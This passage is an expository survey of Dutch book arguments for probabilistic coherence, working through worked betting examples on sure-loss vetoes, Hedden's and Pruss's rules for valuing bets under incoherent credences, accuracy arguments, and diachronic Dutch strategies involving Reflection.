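Judging bets this way can leave the agent with the worse of two bets, even by its own standards. Suppose the bookie first offers the ticket on p for $5.90 and then the ticket on not-p for $4.50. The agent buys the first, expecting to gain 10 cents. It would expect to gain $1.50 from the second, but it has to refuse because the pair would cost $10.40 and pay only $10. If the bookie had offered the tickets in the opposite order, the agent would have bought the better one and refused the worse one.

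The bookie can also profit by choosing which ticket to offer first. Suppose he again charges $5.50 for each ticket and knows that the agent will buy only the first one he offers. If he sold both, he would make exactly $1, so his expected profits on the two tickets must also add up to $1. Whatever he thinks the probability of p is, he therefore expects to make at least 50 cents on one of the tickets, and he can offer that one first.

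| Bookie's credence in p | Expected profit from selling the ticket on p | Expected profit from selling the ticket on not-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +$2.50 | −$1.50 |
| 0.4 | +$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 0.6 | −$0.50 | +$1.50 |
| 0.7 | −$1.50 | +$2.50 |

A bookie with no opinion about p can toss a coin to decide which ticket to offer first. He then makes 50 cents on average, whatever the real chance of p. The veto therefore saves the agent from a certain loss of a dollar, but the agent still loses half that on average. If the agent faced a long series of such offers and judged each one separately from the rest, the bookie could be almost as confident of a profit as if he had sold both tickets every time.

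The bookie has fewer ways to profit from a coherent agent. If its credences are 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p, it will pay $5.50 for the ticket on p but not for the ticket on not-p. At this price, the bookie can expect to profit from it only if he thinks the probability of p is below 0.55.

An agent that receives both offers at once can avoid the problem of order by making what Rabinowicz calls a unified decision, in which it chooses among whole packages. A disunified agent decides on each offer separately. At $5.50 a ticket, the unified agent expects to gain nothing if it buys neither ticket and 50 cents if it buys either ticket alone, and it is sure to lose $1 if it buys both. It will buy one ticket, but its credences give it no reason to prefer either. The bookie can still get it to choose the ticket he wants to sell by taking a few cents off the price.

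### A loss hidden by another bet

The veto becomes less effective as the agent's portfolio grows. Suppose the agent has already paid $5.50 for a $10 ticket on an unrelated proposition q. It then buys the ticket on p. When the bookie offers the ticket on not-p, the agent checks its whole portfolio. The tickets on p and not-p would together lose $1 in every case, but the agent would be $3.50 ahead if q is true. Since the whole portfolio is not sure to lose, the veto does not stop the purchase.

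The bookie can repeat this with other propositions. The agent will buy four complete pairs, each of which loses a dollar for certain, and this lowers its best possible result to 50 cents. On the fifth pair, it buys the first ticket and refuses the second. But that first ticket adds another possible gain of $4.50, which can offset further sure losses, so the agent's whole portfolio is never a Dutch book even though several of the pairs in it are.

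Under a stricter veto, the agent would refuse any bet that was sure to lose when combined with some of the bets it already held, even if its other bets might still win. This would stop it from buying both tickets of any pair. But a new bet can be combined with 20 existing bets in more than a million ways, so checking every combination separately would soon become impractical.

### A lottery in which the veto comes too late

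Even the stricter veto allows an agent to build up a bad portfolio, as long as no set of its bets is completely certain to lose. Suppose a lottery will draw exactly one of 100 numbers, and the agent has credence 0.02 in each. Its credences add up to 2, but additivity requires them to add up to 1. For each number in turn, the bookie offers a ticket that costs 2 cents and pays $1 if that number is drawn. The agent considers this price fair, and it accepts every bet it considers fair if the veto allows it.

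| Tickets held | Total price | Result if the agent has the winning number | Result if it does not | Average result if the draw is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | +$0.98 | −$0.02 | −$0.01 |
| 25 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 49 | $0.98 | +$0.02 | −$0.98 | −$0.49 |
| 50 | $1.00 | $0.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| 51 | $1.02 | −$0.02 | −$1.02 | −$0.51 |

The veto first applies at the 51st ticket, which would make the agent lose at least 2 cents whichever number came up. By then, the agent has spent a dollar on 50 tickets and can no longer gain anything. It gets the dollar back if one of its numbers comes up and loses it if any of the other 50 does.

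Without the veto, the agent would have bought all 100 tickets for $2 and won $1, for a certain loss of $1. In a fair draw, the veto reduces the average loss to 50 cents. But it took effect only when another ticket would have made a loss certain, and each of the 50 tickets the agent had already bought was just as bad a bet.

The agent could refuse any bet that would leave it with no possible gain. Armendt notes that some arguments in this literature count both a sure loss and a possible loss with no chance of a gain as defects. But this rule would stop the agent only one ticket earlier. With 49 tickets, it would gain 2 cents if it held the winning number and lose 98 cents if it did not, and in a fair draw the loss would be slightly more likely.

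Coherence alone would not rule out the 50-ticket portfolio either. An agent certain that the winning number was between 1 and 50, with credence 0.02 in each, would be coherent and would also consider all 50 tickets fair. But its beliefs about the lottery would support its choice. The vigilant agent buys the same tickets only because the bookie started at number 1. If the bookie had started at number 100 and worked down, the agent would have bet as if certain that the winning number was between 51 and 100.

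Schick's formula could stop the agent much earlier, but only if the agent knew what a set of tickets was worth to it. Logic alone gives the value of the tickets on p and not-p, because the pair always pays $10, but it shows only that a set of 25 lottery tickets is worth between nothing and a dollar.

Suppose the agent values any set at 2 cents a ticket, up to a maximum of $1. Each of the first 50 tickets then adds 2 cents to the set's value and the 51st adds nothing, so the agent buys exactly the tickets it would have bought under the veto. Now suppose another agent values a single ticket at 2 cents but any larger set at only 1 cent a ticket. A pair is then worth no more than one ticket, so this agent refuses to pay for a second. It stops with one ticket and loses a cent on average. Both agents give every number the same credence and apply Schick's formula correctly.

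## Valuation rules that protect incoherent credences

Every agent so far has priced a single ticket at credence times stake, and the Dutch book theorem depends on that pricing rule. An incoherent agent that values bets differently may refuse part of the book, sometimes without recalling any earlier bet. Philosophers have proposed two other rules. Under the first, the agent weighs what it would gain by winning against what it would lose by losing, which protects only some incoherent agents. Under the second, the agent values its whole portfolio with a special integral, which protects any agent with monotone credences. Such credences give 0 to the impossible, 1 to the certain, and never less to a proposition than to one that entails it.

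### Weighing the loss as well as the gain

Under the standard rule of credence times stake, the price of a ticket counts as a certain cost. Brian Hedden argued in 2013 that an agent should value a bet like any other action, by its expected utility, which weights each possible outcome by the agent's credence in it. Buying a ticket has two outcomes. If the agent has credence a in a proposition and b in its negation, buying a ticket with stake S at price x is worth

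a(S − x) − bx.

For the agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p, buying the $10 ticket on p for $5.50 is therefore worth 0.6 × $4.50 − 0.6 × $5.50 = −$0.60. It refuses this ticket, and the one on not-p for the same reason, without needing a record of past bets.

Pruss made this calculation in the blog post that the example comes from, although his table misprints the loss as $10. He traces the disagreement between the two rules to the price. The standard rule counts a sure $5.50 as worth $5.50. If the agent instead counts the price separately in each of the two cases, it gets 0.6 × $5.50 twice, or $6.60, which is more than the $6 it thinks the ticket is worth. Pruss admits that $6.60 looks wrong, but he doesn't expect calculations with inconsistent credences to look right.

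The agent breaks even at a price of S × a/(a + b), which here is $5, so it bets on p exactly as a coherent agent with credence 0.5 would. It also stops missing sure gains. If a customer offers $5.50 for each of the two tickets, the agent now expects to make 60 cents on each sale, so it sells both and collects the certain dollar that it missed under the standard rule.

### Where the protection ends

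If a and b sum to 1, the break-even price is the standard price, a × S, so the agent is as exposed as before to any incoherence elsewhere in its credences.

For example, suppose the lottery agent, which had credence 0.02 in each of 100 numbers, also has credence 0.98 that any given number will not come up. Two cents is then a fair price for a $1 ticket under either rule, and without a veto the agent will buy all 100 tickets for $2 and win $1. Even if its credence that any given number will not come up were 1, the agent's price would fall only to 1.96 cents.

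Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, worked out which incoherent agents escape. Write c(A) for the agent's credence in A, and r(A) for its break-even price per dollar of stake:

r(A) = c(A) / (c(A) + c(not-A)).

Assuming that c(A) and c(not-A) never sum to zero, these prices obey the laws of probability if and only if the agent meets three conditions:

1. It gives credence 0 to the impossible.
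2. Its credences in a proposition and in the negation never have opposite signs.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, r(A or B) = r(A) + r(B).

By the Dutch book theorem and its converse, an agent that trades at exactly these prices is safe from Dutch books if it meets all three conditions and vulnerable to one otherwise.

The third condition is the hard one to meet. Suppose exactly one of three cases holds, and the agent has credence 1/3 in each case and 1/2 in each pair of cases. Its price for a $1 ticket on a single case is 40 cents, because (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. The bookie sells it all three tickets for $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever case holds.

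Hedden's example passes the test. His agent has credence 0.7 in the first of three cases and 0 in its negation. It has credence 0 in each of the other two cases and 0.8 in the negation of each. All its prices are 0 or 1, as they would be for someone certain of the first case. It never accepts a bet that loses in that case, so no set of bets it accepts can lose in every case.

Any agent that passes has coherent prices, even though its credences are incoherent. Pruss similarly reports in a comment on his post that further work suggested that incoherent agents protected in this way always make the same decisions as some coherent agent. The rule therefore isn't much of an alternative to coherence, since the agents it protects bet coherently and the others still need to keep track of their bets.

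The safe agents also don't have to be close to coherent. Wroński and Godziszewski include one with negative credences, among them −1/3 in one case and −5/3 in its negation. It is safe only because they count just the bets that it values at exactly zero. If it also took bets that it considered favourable, it would accept a certain loss of $3, which it would value at (−1/3)(−$3) + (−5/3)(−$3) = $6. Being close to coherent doesn't make an agent safe either. Another agent they describe has credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three cases, and its credences in each case and its negation sum to 1. It is only a thousandth away from coherence, but the bookie can still take a tenth of a cent from it for every dollar of stake.

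An agent might try to avoid sure losses altogether by using only its credences in the individual cases. If none of these is negative and at least one is positive, it will make the same choices as a coherent agent. Wroński and Godziszewski reject this method because someone betting on a proposition should consider how likely it is to be true or false, and the agent already has credences in both, though they call the point debatable. The method would also take a bounded agent a lot of work, because the number of cases grows quickly.

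### Pettigrew's two replies

Pettigrew finds Hedden's rule more intuitive in some cases and the standard rule more intuitive in others. Suppose someone has credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation. By the standard rule, they should pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the proposition is true, risking £98 to gain £2 even though they are equally confident of both outcomes. Hedden's limit of £50 seems much more sensible. But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, while Dima has credence 0.01 that it will and Esther has credence 0.99. By Hedden's rule, each should pay up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, because neither gives any weight to losing. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99.

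Pettigrew's first reply is that if both rules are reasonable, an incoherent agent may follow either, and so may accept every bet in some Dutch book, even if it doesn't have to. This revives the Dutch book argument but needs a stronger premise, that credences are irrational if they merely permit a sure loss. He expects anyone who condemns credences that require a sure loss to accept this premise too. The reply has little practical force, though, because an agent that always uses Hedden's rule never acts on the permission.

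Pettigrew adds that incoherent agents need some leeway anyway, because expected utility can depend on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose Cináed must buy one of two £4 tickets. One pays £10 if it rains, and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. His credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But his credence is 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. If he considers only whether it will rain, his expected profit is £2 on the rain ticket and nothing on the other. If he considers the wind too, these values are reversed. Pettigrew concludes that Cináed may choose either ticket. Hedden answered that the rule is fine and Cináed's credences are irrational.

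Pettigrew's second reply accepts Hedden's rule and does without Dutch books. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible case, and a Dutch book is bad because refusing all the bets dominates accepting them. Hedden's agent can't be led into a Dutch book, but it can still choose a dominated option:

| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Value to Hedden's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
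| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The agent picks B, although A is better in every case. Pettigrew proves that an agent using this rule always values a dominating option more highly if and only if its credences are coherent credences multiplied by some constant greater than 0 and no greater than 1. To show that the constant must be 1, he returns to Dima, who has some credence in a proposition and none in its negation. He thinks even Hedden's supporters should use the standard rule in such cases. An agent with credence below 1 in a tautology and 0 in its negation is in the same position, so it will sell a ticket on the tautology too cheaply.

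The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p has the same weakness if it gives "p or not-p" credence 1. It values a certain $10 at $10, but it values an option that pays $9 if p is true and $9.01 if p is false at about $10.81 (0.6 × $9 + 0.6 × $9.01). It therefore chooses the second option, even though that option pays less whether or not p is true.

This depends on dividing the possibilities differently for the two options. Pruss had suggested using the same division for both, fine enough that each option has a constant payoff within each part. The certain $10 then counts as 0.6 × $10 twice, or $12, and the agent chooses it. Hedden's agent would also choose correctly with a shared division, valuing option A at 54.6 and option B at 51.8. Pettigrew's second reply is therefore strong against Hedden's version of the rule but does not affect Pruss's version. Pruss acknowledges, though, that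 some incoherent agents can still face Dutch books under his version, and the lottery agent is one of them.

### Adding up payoffs level by level

To protect more agents, Pruss changed how they calculate expected value. The usual method groups together the cases in which a portfolio pays the same amount, multiplies each payoff by the credence in getting exactly that amount, and adds the results. *Expected utility and inconsistent credences* (Pruss 2019) compares this block method with one that uses level sets, the sets of cases where the payoff is above or below a given amount.

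The level-set method is easiest to follow when no payoff is negative. The agent starts with the lowest payoff, which it is sure to get. It multiplies the step up to the next payoff by its credence in getting more than the lowest one, and continues in this way to the top. In general, if U is what the portfolio pays, its value is

E(U) = ∫₀^∞ c(U > y) dy − ∫₋∞^0 c(U < y) dy.

The first integral adds up the possible gains, weighting each small slice by the agent's credence in gaining more than that amount. The second does the same for losses. For coherent credences, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

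Pruss illustrates the difference with an agent that has credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails, and 1 in "heads or tails". Both methods value a certain $100 at $100. If the payoff changes to $99 on heads and $101 on tails, the block method values it at 0.01 × $99 + 0.01 × $101 = $2. The level-set method counts the guaranteed $99 in full and adds 0.01 × $2 for the extra $2 on tails, which gives $99.02. Pruss recommends the level-set method as "harm reduction" for agents whose credences are inconsistent but monotone.

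An agent must also decide whether to value each new bet separately or together with its portfolio. In another post, Pruss lists five procedures, which all give the same result when credences are coherent. He distinguishes a simple Dutch book, which the agent accepts when it holds no other bets, from an incremental one, which it accepts after taking others.

| How the agent calculates value | What it values | Dutch books |
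|---|---|---|
| Directly, as credence times stake | Each bet | Simple ones for all incoherent credences |
| Block method | Each bet | Conjecture: incremental ones for some incoherent monotone credences, but not all |
| Block method | Whole portfolio | Conjecture: incremental ones for all credences that violate additivity |
| Level-set method | Each bet | Left open |
| Level-set method | Whole portfolio | None of either kind for monotone credences |

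The lottery agent partly settles the case Hedden left open. For a single ticket, the level-set method gives the same value as his calculation, so an agent that judges each ticket separately still considers all 100 fair at 2 cents each. Its credences can be monotone, so at least some monotone credences allow Dutch books under this procedure. The level-set method fully protects only an agent that remembers which bets it already holds.

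### Why a Dutch book cannot get through

*Do inconsistent credences lead to Dutch Books?* (Pruss 2019) sets out the proof, which is an induction on the number of bets. Suppose the agent accepts a bet only if it raises the value of the whole portfolio.

1. An agent with no bets has a portfolio worth 0.
2. Each bet it accepts raises that value, so the value never falls below 0, however many bets it accepts.
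3. Now take a portfolio that loses at least L dollars in every case. It is impossible for this portfolio to pay more than 0, so the agent's credence in that is 0 and the first integral is 0. For every amount y between −L and 0, it is certain that the portfolio pays less than y, so the agent's credence in that is 1 and the second integral is at least L. The portfolio is worth −L or less.
4. By step 2, the agent never holds a portfolio with a negative value, so it never holds this one.

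This part of the proof assumes only that the agent gives credence 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, and has no negative credences.

Monotonicity is needed to rule out incremental Dutch books. Suppose a series of bets leaves the agent with a portfolio that pays less in every case than the one it started with. Wherever the new portfolio pays more than some amount y, the old one does too. If the agent's credences are monotone, it can't be more confident that the new portfolio pays more than y than that the old one does. Similarly, it can't be less confident that the new portfolio pays less than y than that the old one does. The agent therefore values the new portfolio no more than the old one. Since it accepts only bets that raise its portfolio's value, it can't accept every bet in the series.

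Pruss (2019), in *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism*, shows that the argument works not only for the integral but for any way of valuing whole portfolios that gives an empty portfolio the value 0 and never values a portfolio above one that pays at least as much in every case.

Agents that also accept bets that leave the value of their portfolio unchanged need stronger conditions. Suppose an agent has credence 0 in heads, 0 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". It assigns value 0 to a portfolio that wins $1.50 on heads and loses 50 cents on tails. Giving away 50 cents leaves that value at 0, so the agent may do it. Pruss excludes such losses by requiring positive credence in everything possible, and more credence in a proposition than in any stronger one.

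People don't always have monotone credences. Pettigrew describes Aarav, who believes more strongly that the Eiffel Tower is over 200 metres tall than that it is over 100 metres tall. Suppose his credences are 0.9 and 0.8, and he holds a $10 ticket on "over 100 metres". He will pay 50 cents to exchange it for a $10 ticket on "over 200 metres", because he values the old ticket at $8 and the new one at $8.50 after the fee. The new ticket never pays when the old one wouldn't, so the exchange leaves him at least 50 cents worse off whatever the tower's height.

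Pruss (2021) developed the idea in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, using two versions of the integral. The second version adds a constant to every payoff, large enough to make them all non-negative, and subtracts it at the end. In the later *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss prefers this version because the zero point on a utility scale is usually arbitrary and shouldn't affect decisions. If an agent gives credence 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, this version always gives a dominated portfolio a lower value if and only if the agent's credences are monotone.

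He also corrects a mistake in the 2021 proof that this version avoids Dutch books. The original theorem required that no credence be negative, but the corrected one requires that none exceed 1. Monotone credences meet both requirements, so the result still holds for them.

### Two coin bets at credence 0.8

An agent has credence 0.8 in heads, 0.8 in tails, 1 in "heads or tails" and 0 in "neither". It already has $2 that doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Someone offers it a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails, and then a second bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $2 on heads. Together, the two bets are certain to lose $1.

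| Portfolio | Heads | Tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 either way | $2 | $2 | 2 |
| After the first bet | $3 | $0 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| After the mirror bet as well | $1 | $1 | 1 |

The first bet raises the portfolio's value from 2 to 2.4, so the agent accepts it. The mirror bet would then lower the value from 2.4 to 1, so the agent refuses it. If the agent had forgotten the first bet, it would have accepted the mirror bet.

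The sure-loss veto would not have stopped the second purchase if the agent counted the $2 as part of its portfolio, because the portfolio would still be worth $1 either way, which is not a loss. The level-set method does stop it, because the portfolio would be worse in every case than the one the agent started with.

The example comes from a reader of Pruss's blog, who first gave it without the $2 and then corrected himself. Under the original integral, an agent that starts with nothing values the first bet at 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.8 and refuses it. Under the shifted version, the bet is worth −2 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.4 no matter what the agent starts with.

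The shifted version also reproduces Schick's answer for the agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p. The first $10 ticket is worth $6 to that agent, and the second adds only $4. Unlike Schick's formula, the shifted version also gives a value for a set of bets. A set of lottery tickets is worth $1 times the agent's credence that one of the set's numbers will come up. But monotonicity allows that credence to rise by 0.02 with each new number until it reaches 1, so the lottery agent may still buy 50 bad tickets.

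Avoiding Dutch books doesn't make the individual bets any better. If the coin is fair, the first bet and its mirror each lose 50 cents on average. The agent accepts whichever comes first, as it did under the sure-loss veto. The same reader thought accepting either one was unreasonable. A coherent agent with credence 0.5 in each side refuses both.

A bet that comes between the two can even lead the agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose that after the first bet, the agent gets a free ticket that pays $5 on tails. It now holds $3 on heads and $5 on tails, which it values at 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. The mirror bet would change this to $1 on heads and $6 on tails, worth 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so the agent accepts. If it had refused both coin bets, it would have had $2 on heads and $7 on tails, a dollar more in either case. This doesn't contradict Pruss's theorem, which compares the agent's portfolio with its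 earlier ones. Because of the free ticket, none of those pays more than the final portfolio on both heads and tails.

Finally, the agent needs a lot of credences. The blog's reader pointed out that to be able to value any bet on one roll of a die in this way, it needs a credence in each of the 64 sets of outcomes. Pruss replied that the block method is demanding too, because an agent with inconsistent credences that learns of a further uncertainty, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, may have to recalculate the value of a bet on the die, even though rain has no effect on the payoff. The same reader wondered whether an agent that knows its credences are inconsistent would do better to reconcile them. Pruss agreed, but asked what an agent should do if it doesn't know they are inconsistent.

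### Is the agent also safe from accuracy arguments?

Some philosophers argue for coherence without mentioning bets. They use a scoring rule to measure how far credences are from the truth, with lower scores being better. A simple rule adds up the squared differences between the agent's credences and the propositions' truth values, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. The agent with credence 0.8 in both heads and tails scores 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 however the coin lands. A coherent agent with credence 0.5 in each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and so is more accurate in both cases.

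The result doesn't depend on squaring the distances. A scoring rule is proper if no coherent agent expects any other credences to score better than its own, and strictly proper if every coherent agent expects all other credences to score worse. Pruss cites proofs that if a strictly proper rule's scores change smoothly as coherent credences change, then for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones score better in every case.

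If the agent with credence 0.8 on both sides accepts the squared-distance rule, it can't dismiss this as an outsider's judgement, because by its own calculation it should switch to the coherent credences. The level-set integral values a fixed amount at that amount, so the agent expects a penalty of 0.68 with its own credences and 0.50 with the coherent ones.

Its best defence is to reject the scoring rule. Pruss argues that the case for proper rules rests on the idea that reasonable credences shouldn't give their holder grounds to abandon them without new evidence. Someone who thinks some incoherent credences are reasonable will want the same protection for those credences too. But no scoring rule can provide this if, for all incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better in every case, because an agent that respects dominance would always expect those to score better. The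 defender of incoherent credences therefore has grounds to resist the accuracy argument. Pruss describes three ways to respond to it:

- Reject the further conditions on scoring rules, such as strict propriety or continuity.
- Accept all the conditions, and conclude that no good scoring rule exists where incoherent credences are an option.
- Deny that all coherent credences are reasonable, for instance because some give credence 0 to things that are possible. The argument for proper rules then no longer covers all coherent credences, which the theorem requires.

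Strict propriety is the most natural requirement. A reader commenting on Pruss's first attempt at this argument gave a short proof that it can't be extended to all monotone credences if the rule treats heads and tails alike. An agent with equal credences in heads and tails gets the same score however the coin lands, so everyone using the level-set method agrees on what that score will be. An agent with 0.8 on both sides and an agent with 0.5 on both sides therefore can't each expect to score strictly better than the other, as strict propriety would require. Pruss concluded that anyone who allows all monotone credences should accept that other credences are sometimes as good as their own.

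Some versions of the accuracy argument also assume that the total score is the sum of the scores for each proposition. Pruss objects with an example about Bob's age. Alice has credence 0.9 that he is 77 and 0.1 that he is 78, while Darin has credence 0.9 that he is 27 and 0.1 that he is 28. They give every other single age credence 0 and agree about all sets of two or more ages. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But all four ages they disagree about are wrong either way, so an additive rule must give the same difference between their scores in both cases. This objection doesn't defeat the more recent proofs, which don't assume additivity.

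With these replies the incoherent agent's position is consistent, but the agent has to give up a familiar measure of accuracy on which it does worse whatever happens. Pruss himself thinks the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for coherence, but not much. He grants that they are stronger against someone who is sure that all coherent credences are reasonable but undecided about incoherent ones. If that person also finds it plausible that strict propriety holds for all reasonable credences, they have a reason to rule out incoherent ones, because it can't hold for all reasonable credences if some of those are incoherent.

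## Bets spread over time: whether memory and foresight are enough

A Dutch strategy, in which the bookie spreads his bets over time, can exploit a coherent agent that expects its own judgement to slip. Neither a perfect memory of its earlier bets nor perfect knowledge of the bookie's plans is enough to protect the agent.

### Buying for $15 and selling for $10

Rabinowicz illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. On Monday, an agent suspects that by Friday it will have too little confidence in some proposition A. Let E be the proposition that its credence in A on Friday will be 1/2 or lower. On Monday, its credence in E is 1/5, and its credence in A on the supposition that E is true is 3/4. In other words, it thinks that if it comes to doubt A, A will probably be true all the same. The bookie plans three trades:

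- On Monday, he sells the agent a ticket on E for $1, with a stake of $5.
- Also on Monday, he sells it a conditional ticket on A for $15, with a stake of $20. If E is false, he cancels this ticket and refunds the $15.
- On Friday, but only if E is true, he offers the agent $10 for a ticket on A with a stake of $20.

The agent finds every trade acceptable at the time. On Monday, it values the ticket on E at 1/5 × $5 = $1 and the conditional ticket at 3/4 × $20 = $15. On Friday, if E is true, it thinks a $20 ticket on A is worth $10 at most, so it is willing to sell one for $10.

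| Case | Ticket on E | Conditional ticket on A | Friday's sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E false | −$1 | Refunded | No offer | −$1 |
| E true, A true | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| E true, A false | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |

If E is true, the agent buys a ticket for $15 and sells an identical one for $10. The ticket on E spreads this $5 loss over all cases, so the agent loses money even if its credence never slips. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) gives a general method for constructing such strategies. The certain loss is the stake times the gap between the earlier and later credences, times the agent's credence that the gap will appear. Here that is $20 × 1/4 × 1/5 = $1.

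### Distrusting one's later judgement

The agent violates the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984 with a Dutch strategy of this kind. Under this principle, an agent's present credence in A, on the supposition that its later credence in A will be x, should also be x. To comply, the agent in the example would have to lower its conditional credence from 3/4 to 1/2 or less.

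Complying with Reflection would often be foolish. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes someone who is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks they will think they can. If they know they will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires them to be certain now that they will be able to drive safely afterwards. Changing one's credences is the obvious way to fix ordinary incoherence, but here it would mean trusting a judgement one has good reason to distrust.

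An agent that plans to revise its credences badly is in a different position. The standard method of revision is conditioning. When the agent learns that e is true, its new credence in A becomes its previous credence in A on the supposition of e. Skyrms reports a proof by David Lewis that an agent that announces in advance how it will respond to an observation is safe from Dutch strategies only if its present credences are coherent and its rule is conditioning. An agent that meets both conditions is safe, because a bookie can achieve nothing by waiting that he couldn't achieve by betting today.

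An agent can intend to condition on new evidence and still suspect that it will fail to. *Diachronic Dutch Books* describes Briggs's view that failing to condition makes an agent incoherent, while suspecting that it might fail may only show self-doubt. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that a coherent agent that conditions but violates Reflection faces no sure loss once we drop some doubtful assumptions about its infallibility.

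In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace much of this dispute to whether agents always know their own credences. They consider an agent with credence 1/2 that a coin will land heads. If the coin lands heads, the agent will become certain of heads, but if it lands tails, the agent's credence in heads will stay at 1/2. The agent's expected later credence in heads is therefore 3/4, which violates Reflection.

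A bookie who sees only the agent's prices can exploit this. Today he pays the agent 25 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow, if the agent's price for a $1 ticket on heads is still 50 cents, he sells the agent one. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses 25 cents on the first ticket. If it lands tails, the agent gains 25 cents on the first ticket but loses 50 cents on the second, a net loss of 25 cents. The agent could stop him by noticing its own price, since a price of 50 cents means the coin landed tails.

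Zollman and Dorst conclude that if the bookie can respond to what the agent does, an agent unsure of its own credences will either correct itself in this way or remain exploitable. If the bookie must fix all his bets and prices in advance, the agent is immune. These results assume that the agent is known to act reliably on its credences. They also extend the rule that the bookie may know no more than the agent by requiring him to share the agent's computational limits, unless we regard those limits as irrational.

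### An agent that remembers everything and sells anyway

Suppose E is true in Rabinowicz's example, and on Friday the agent remembers both of Monday's purchases. It has made $4 on the ticket on E. Counting the conditional ticket, it will finish $9 ahead if A is true and $11 behind if A is false. If it accepts the bookie's last offer, it will finish $1 behind either way.

| Credence in A on Friday | Value of refusing to sell | Value of selling |
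|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$1 | −$1 |
| 0.3 | −$5 | −$1 |
| 0.1 | −$9 | −$1 |

An agent with credence 0.3 in A knows that the sale will make its loss certain, but still expects to be $4 better off by selling. Memory prevents the sure loss only if the agent is exactly indifferent to the sale and happens to refuse it, or if it acts against its current view.

Memory was enough for the agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p because it could see that the pair of tickets was a bad deal. In this case, the loss comes from the change in credence. On Monday, the agent thought its two purchases were worth exactly what it paid for them. By Friday, at credence 0.3, it thinks they have left it $5 worse off, even before the bookie makes his last offer. Pruss's proof that an agent can protect itself by valuing its whole portfolio doesn't apply, because a change in credence can lower the portfolio's value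 without any bet.

The sure-loss veto would forbid the sale, which may hurt the agent. Refusing to sell earns $4 on average if A is true in three-quarters of the cases where E is true, but loses $6 on average if A is true in only a quarter of them. Selling loses $1 either way. The veto therefore replaces a certain loss of $1 with a possible loss of $11, which makes sense only if the agent was right on Monday to distrust its later judgement.

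### Seeing the trap in advance

The agent might do better by looking ahead. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1987 that an agent that knows the bookie's plan will refuse the early bets, and Maher later argued this in more detail.

In Maher's example, someone thinks there is an even chance that they will have ten drinks tonight. The bookie offers them a bet that wins $2 if they have the drinks and can't drive safely afterwards, loses $2 if they have the drinks and can, and loses $1 if they don't have the drinks. They are sure that they couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, so they value this bet at 50 cents. If they do get drunk, the bookie will offer a second bet, which wins $1 if they can drive safely and loses $3 if they can't. By then they will be sure that they can, so they will accept. They lose $1 overall in every case.

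While still sober, the person can work out that they would accept the second bet if drunk. That makes the first bet worth −$1 to them, so they refuse it. Maher compares the second bet to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely can reasonably reject an even-money bet on rain if they would have to pay tax on their winnings and couldn't deduct their losses.

This defence depends on what the agent knows about the bookie. If the drinker thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that the second offer will follow the drinks, the first bet has a positive expected value, and they should take it. They may then lose $1, but the loss is no longer certain, because they win $2 if they get drunk, can't drive safely and never receive the second offer. Maher sees nothing irrational in taking such a risk. He observes that walking past a neighbour's house gives the neighbour a chance to shoot you,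 but this doesn't make going for a walk irrational.

### The persistent bookie

Skyrms noticed that Levi and Maher had assumed the bookie would stop making offers after a refusal. Suppose instead that he will make Friday's offer whenever E is true, whatever the agent did on Monday. Suppose also that he adds a small reward, say 10 cents, to each trade, and that the agent knows all of this.

If the agent refuses both of Monday's tickets, it still expects to sell a ticket on A on Friday if E is true, because the sale will look attractive by then. On Monday, it thinks that sale would be a mistake. It now has to compare two results:

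| Monday's decision | E false | E true, A true | E true, A false | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both tickets | −$0.80 | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$0.78 |
| Refuse both tickets | $0 | −$9.90 | +$10.10 | −$0.98 |

The agent prefers to buy the tickets even though it knows it will lose money whatever happens, so, as Skyrms puts it, "seeing it coming" does not help. In effect, the tickets insure the agent against its own mistake on Friday. The two expected values differ by 20 cents, which is the total of the two rewards it collects on Monday.

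Skyrms supposes that the bookie starts with the same credences as the agent and revises them by conditioning. On Friday, if E is true, the bookie will value a $20 ticket on A at $15, so he will be happy to buy one for $10 whether or not the agent bought anything on Monday.

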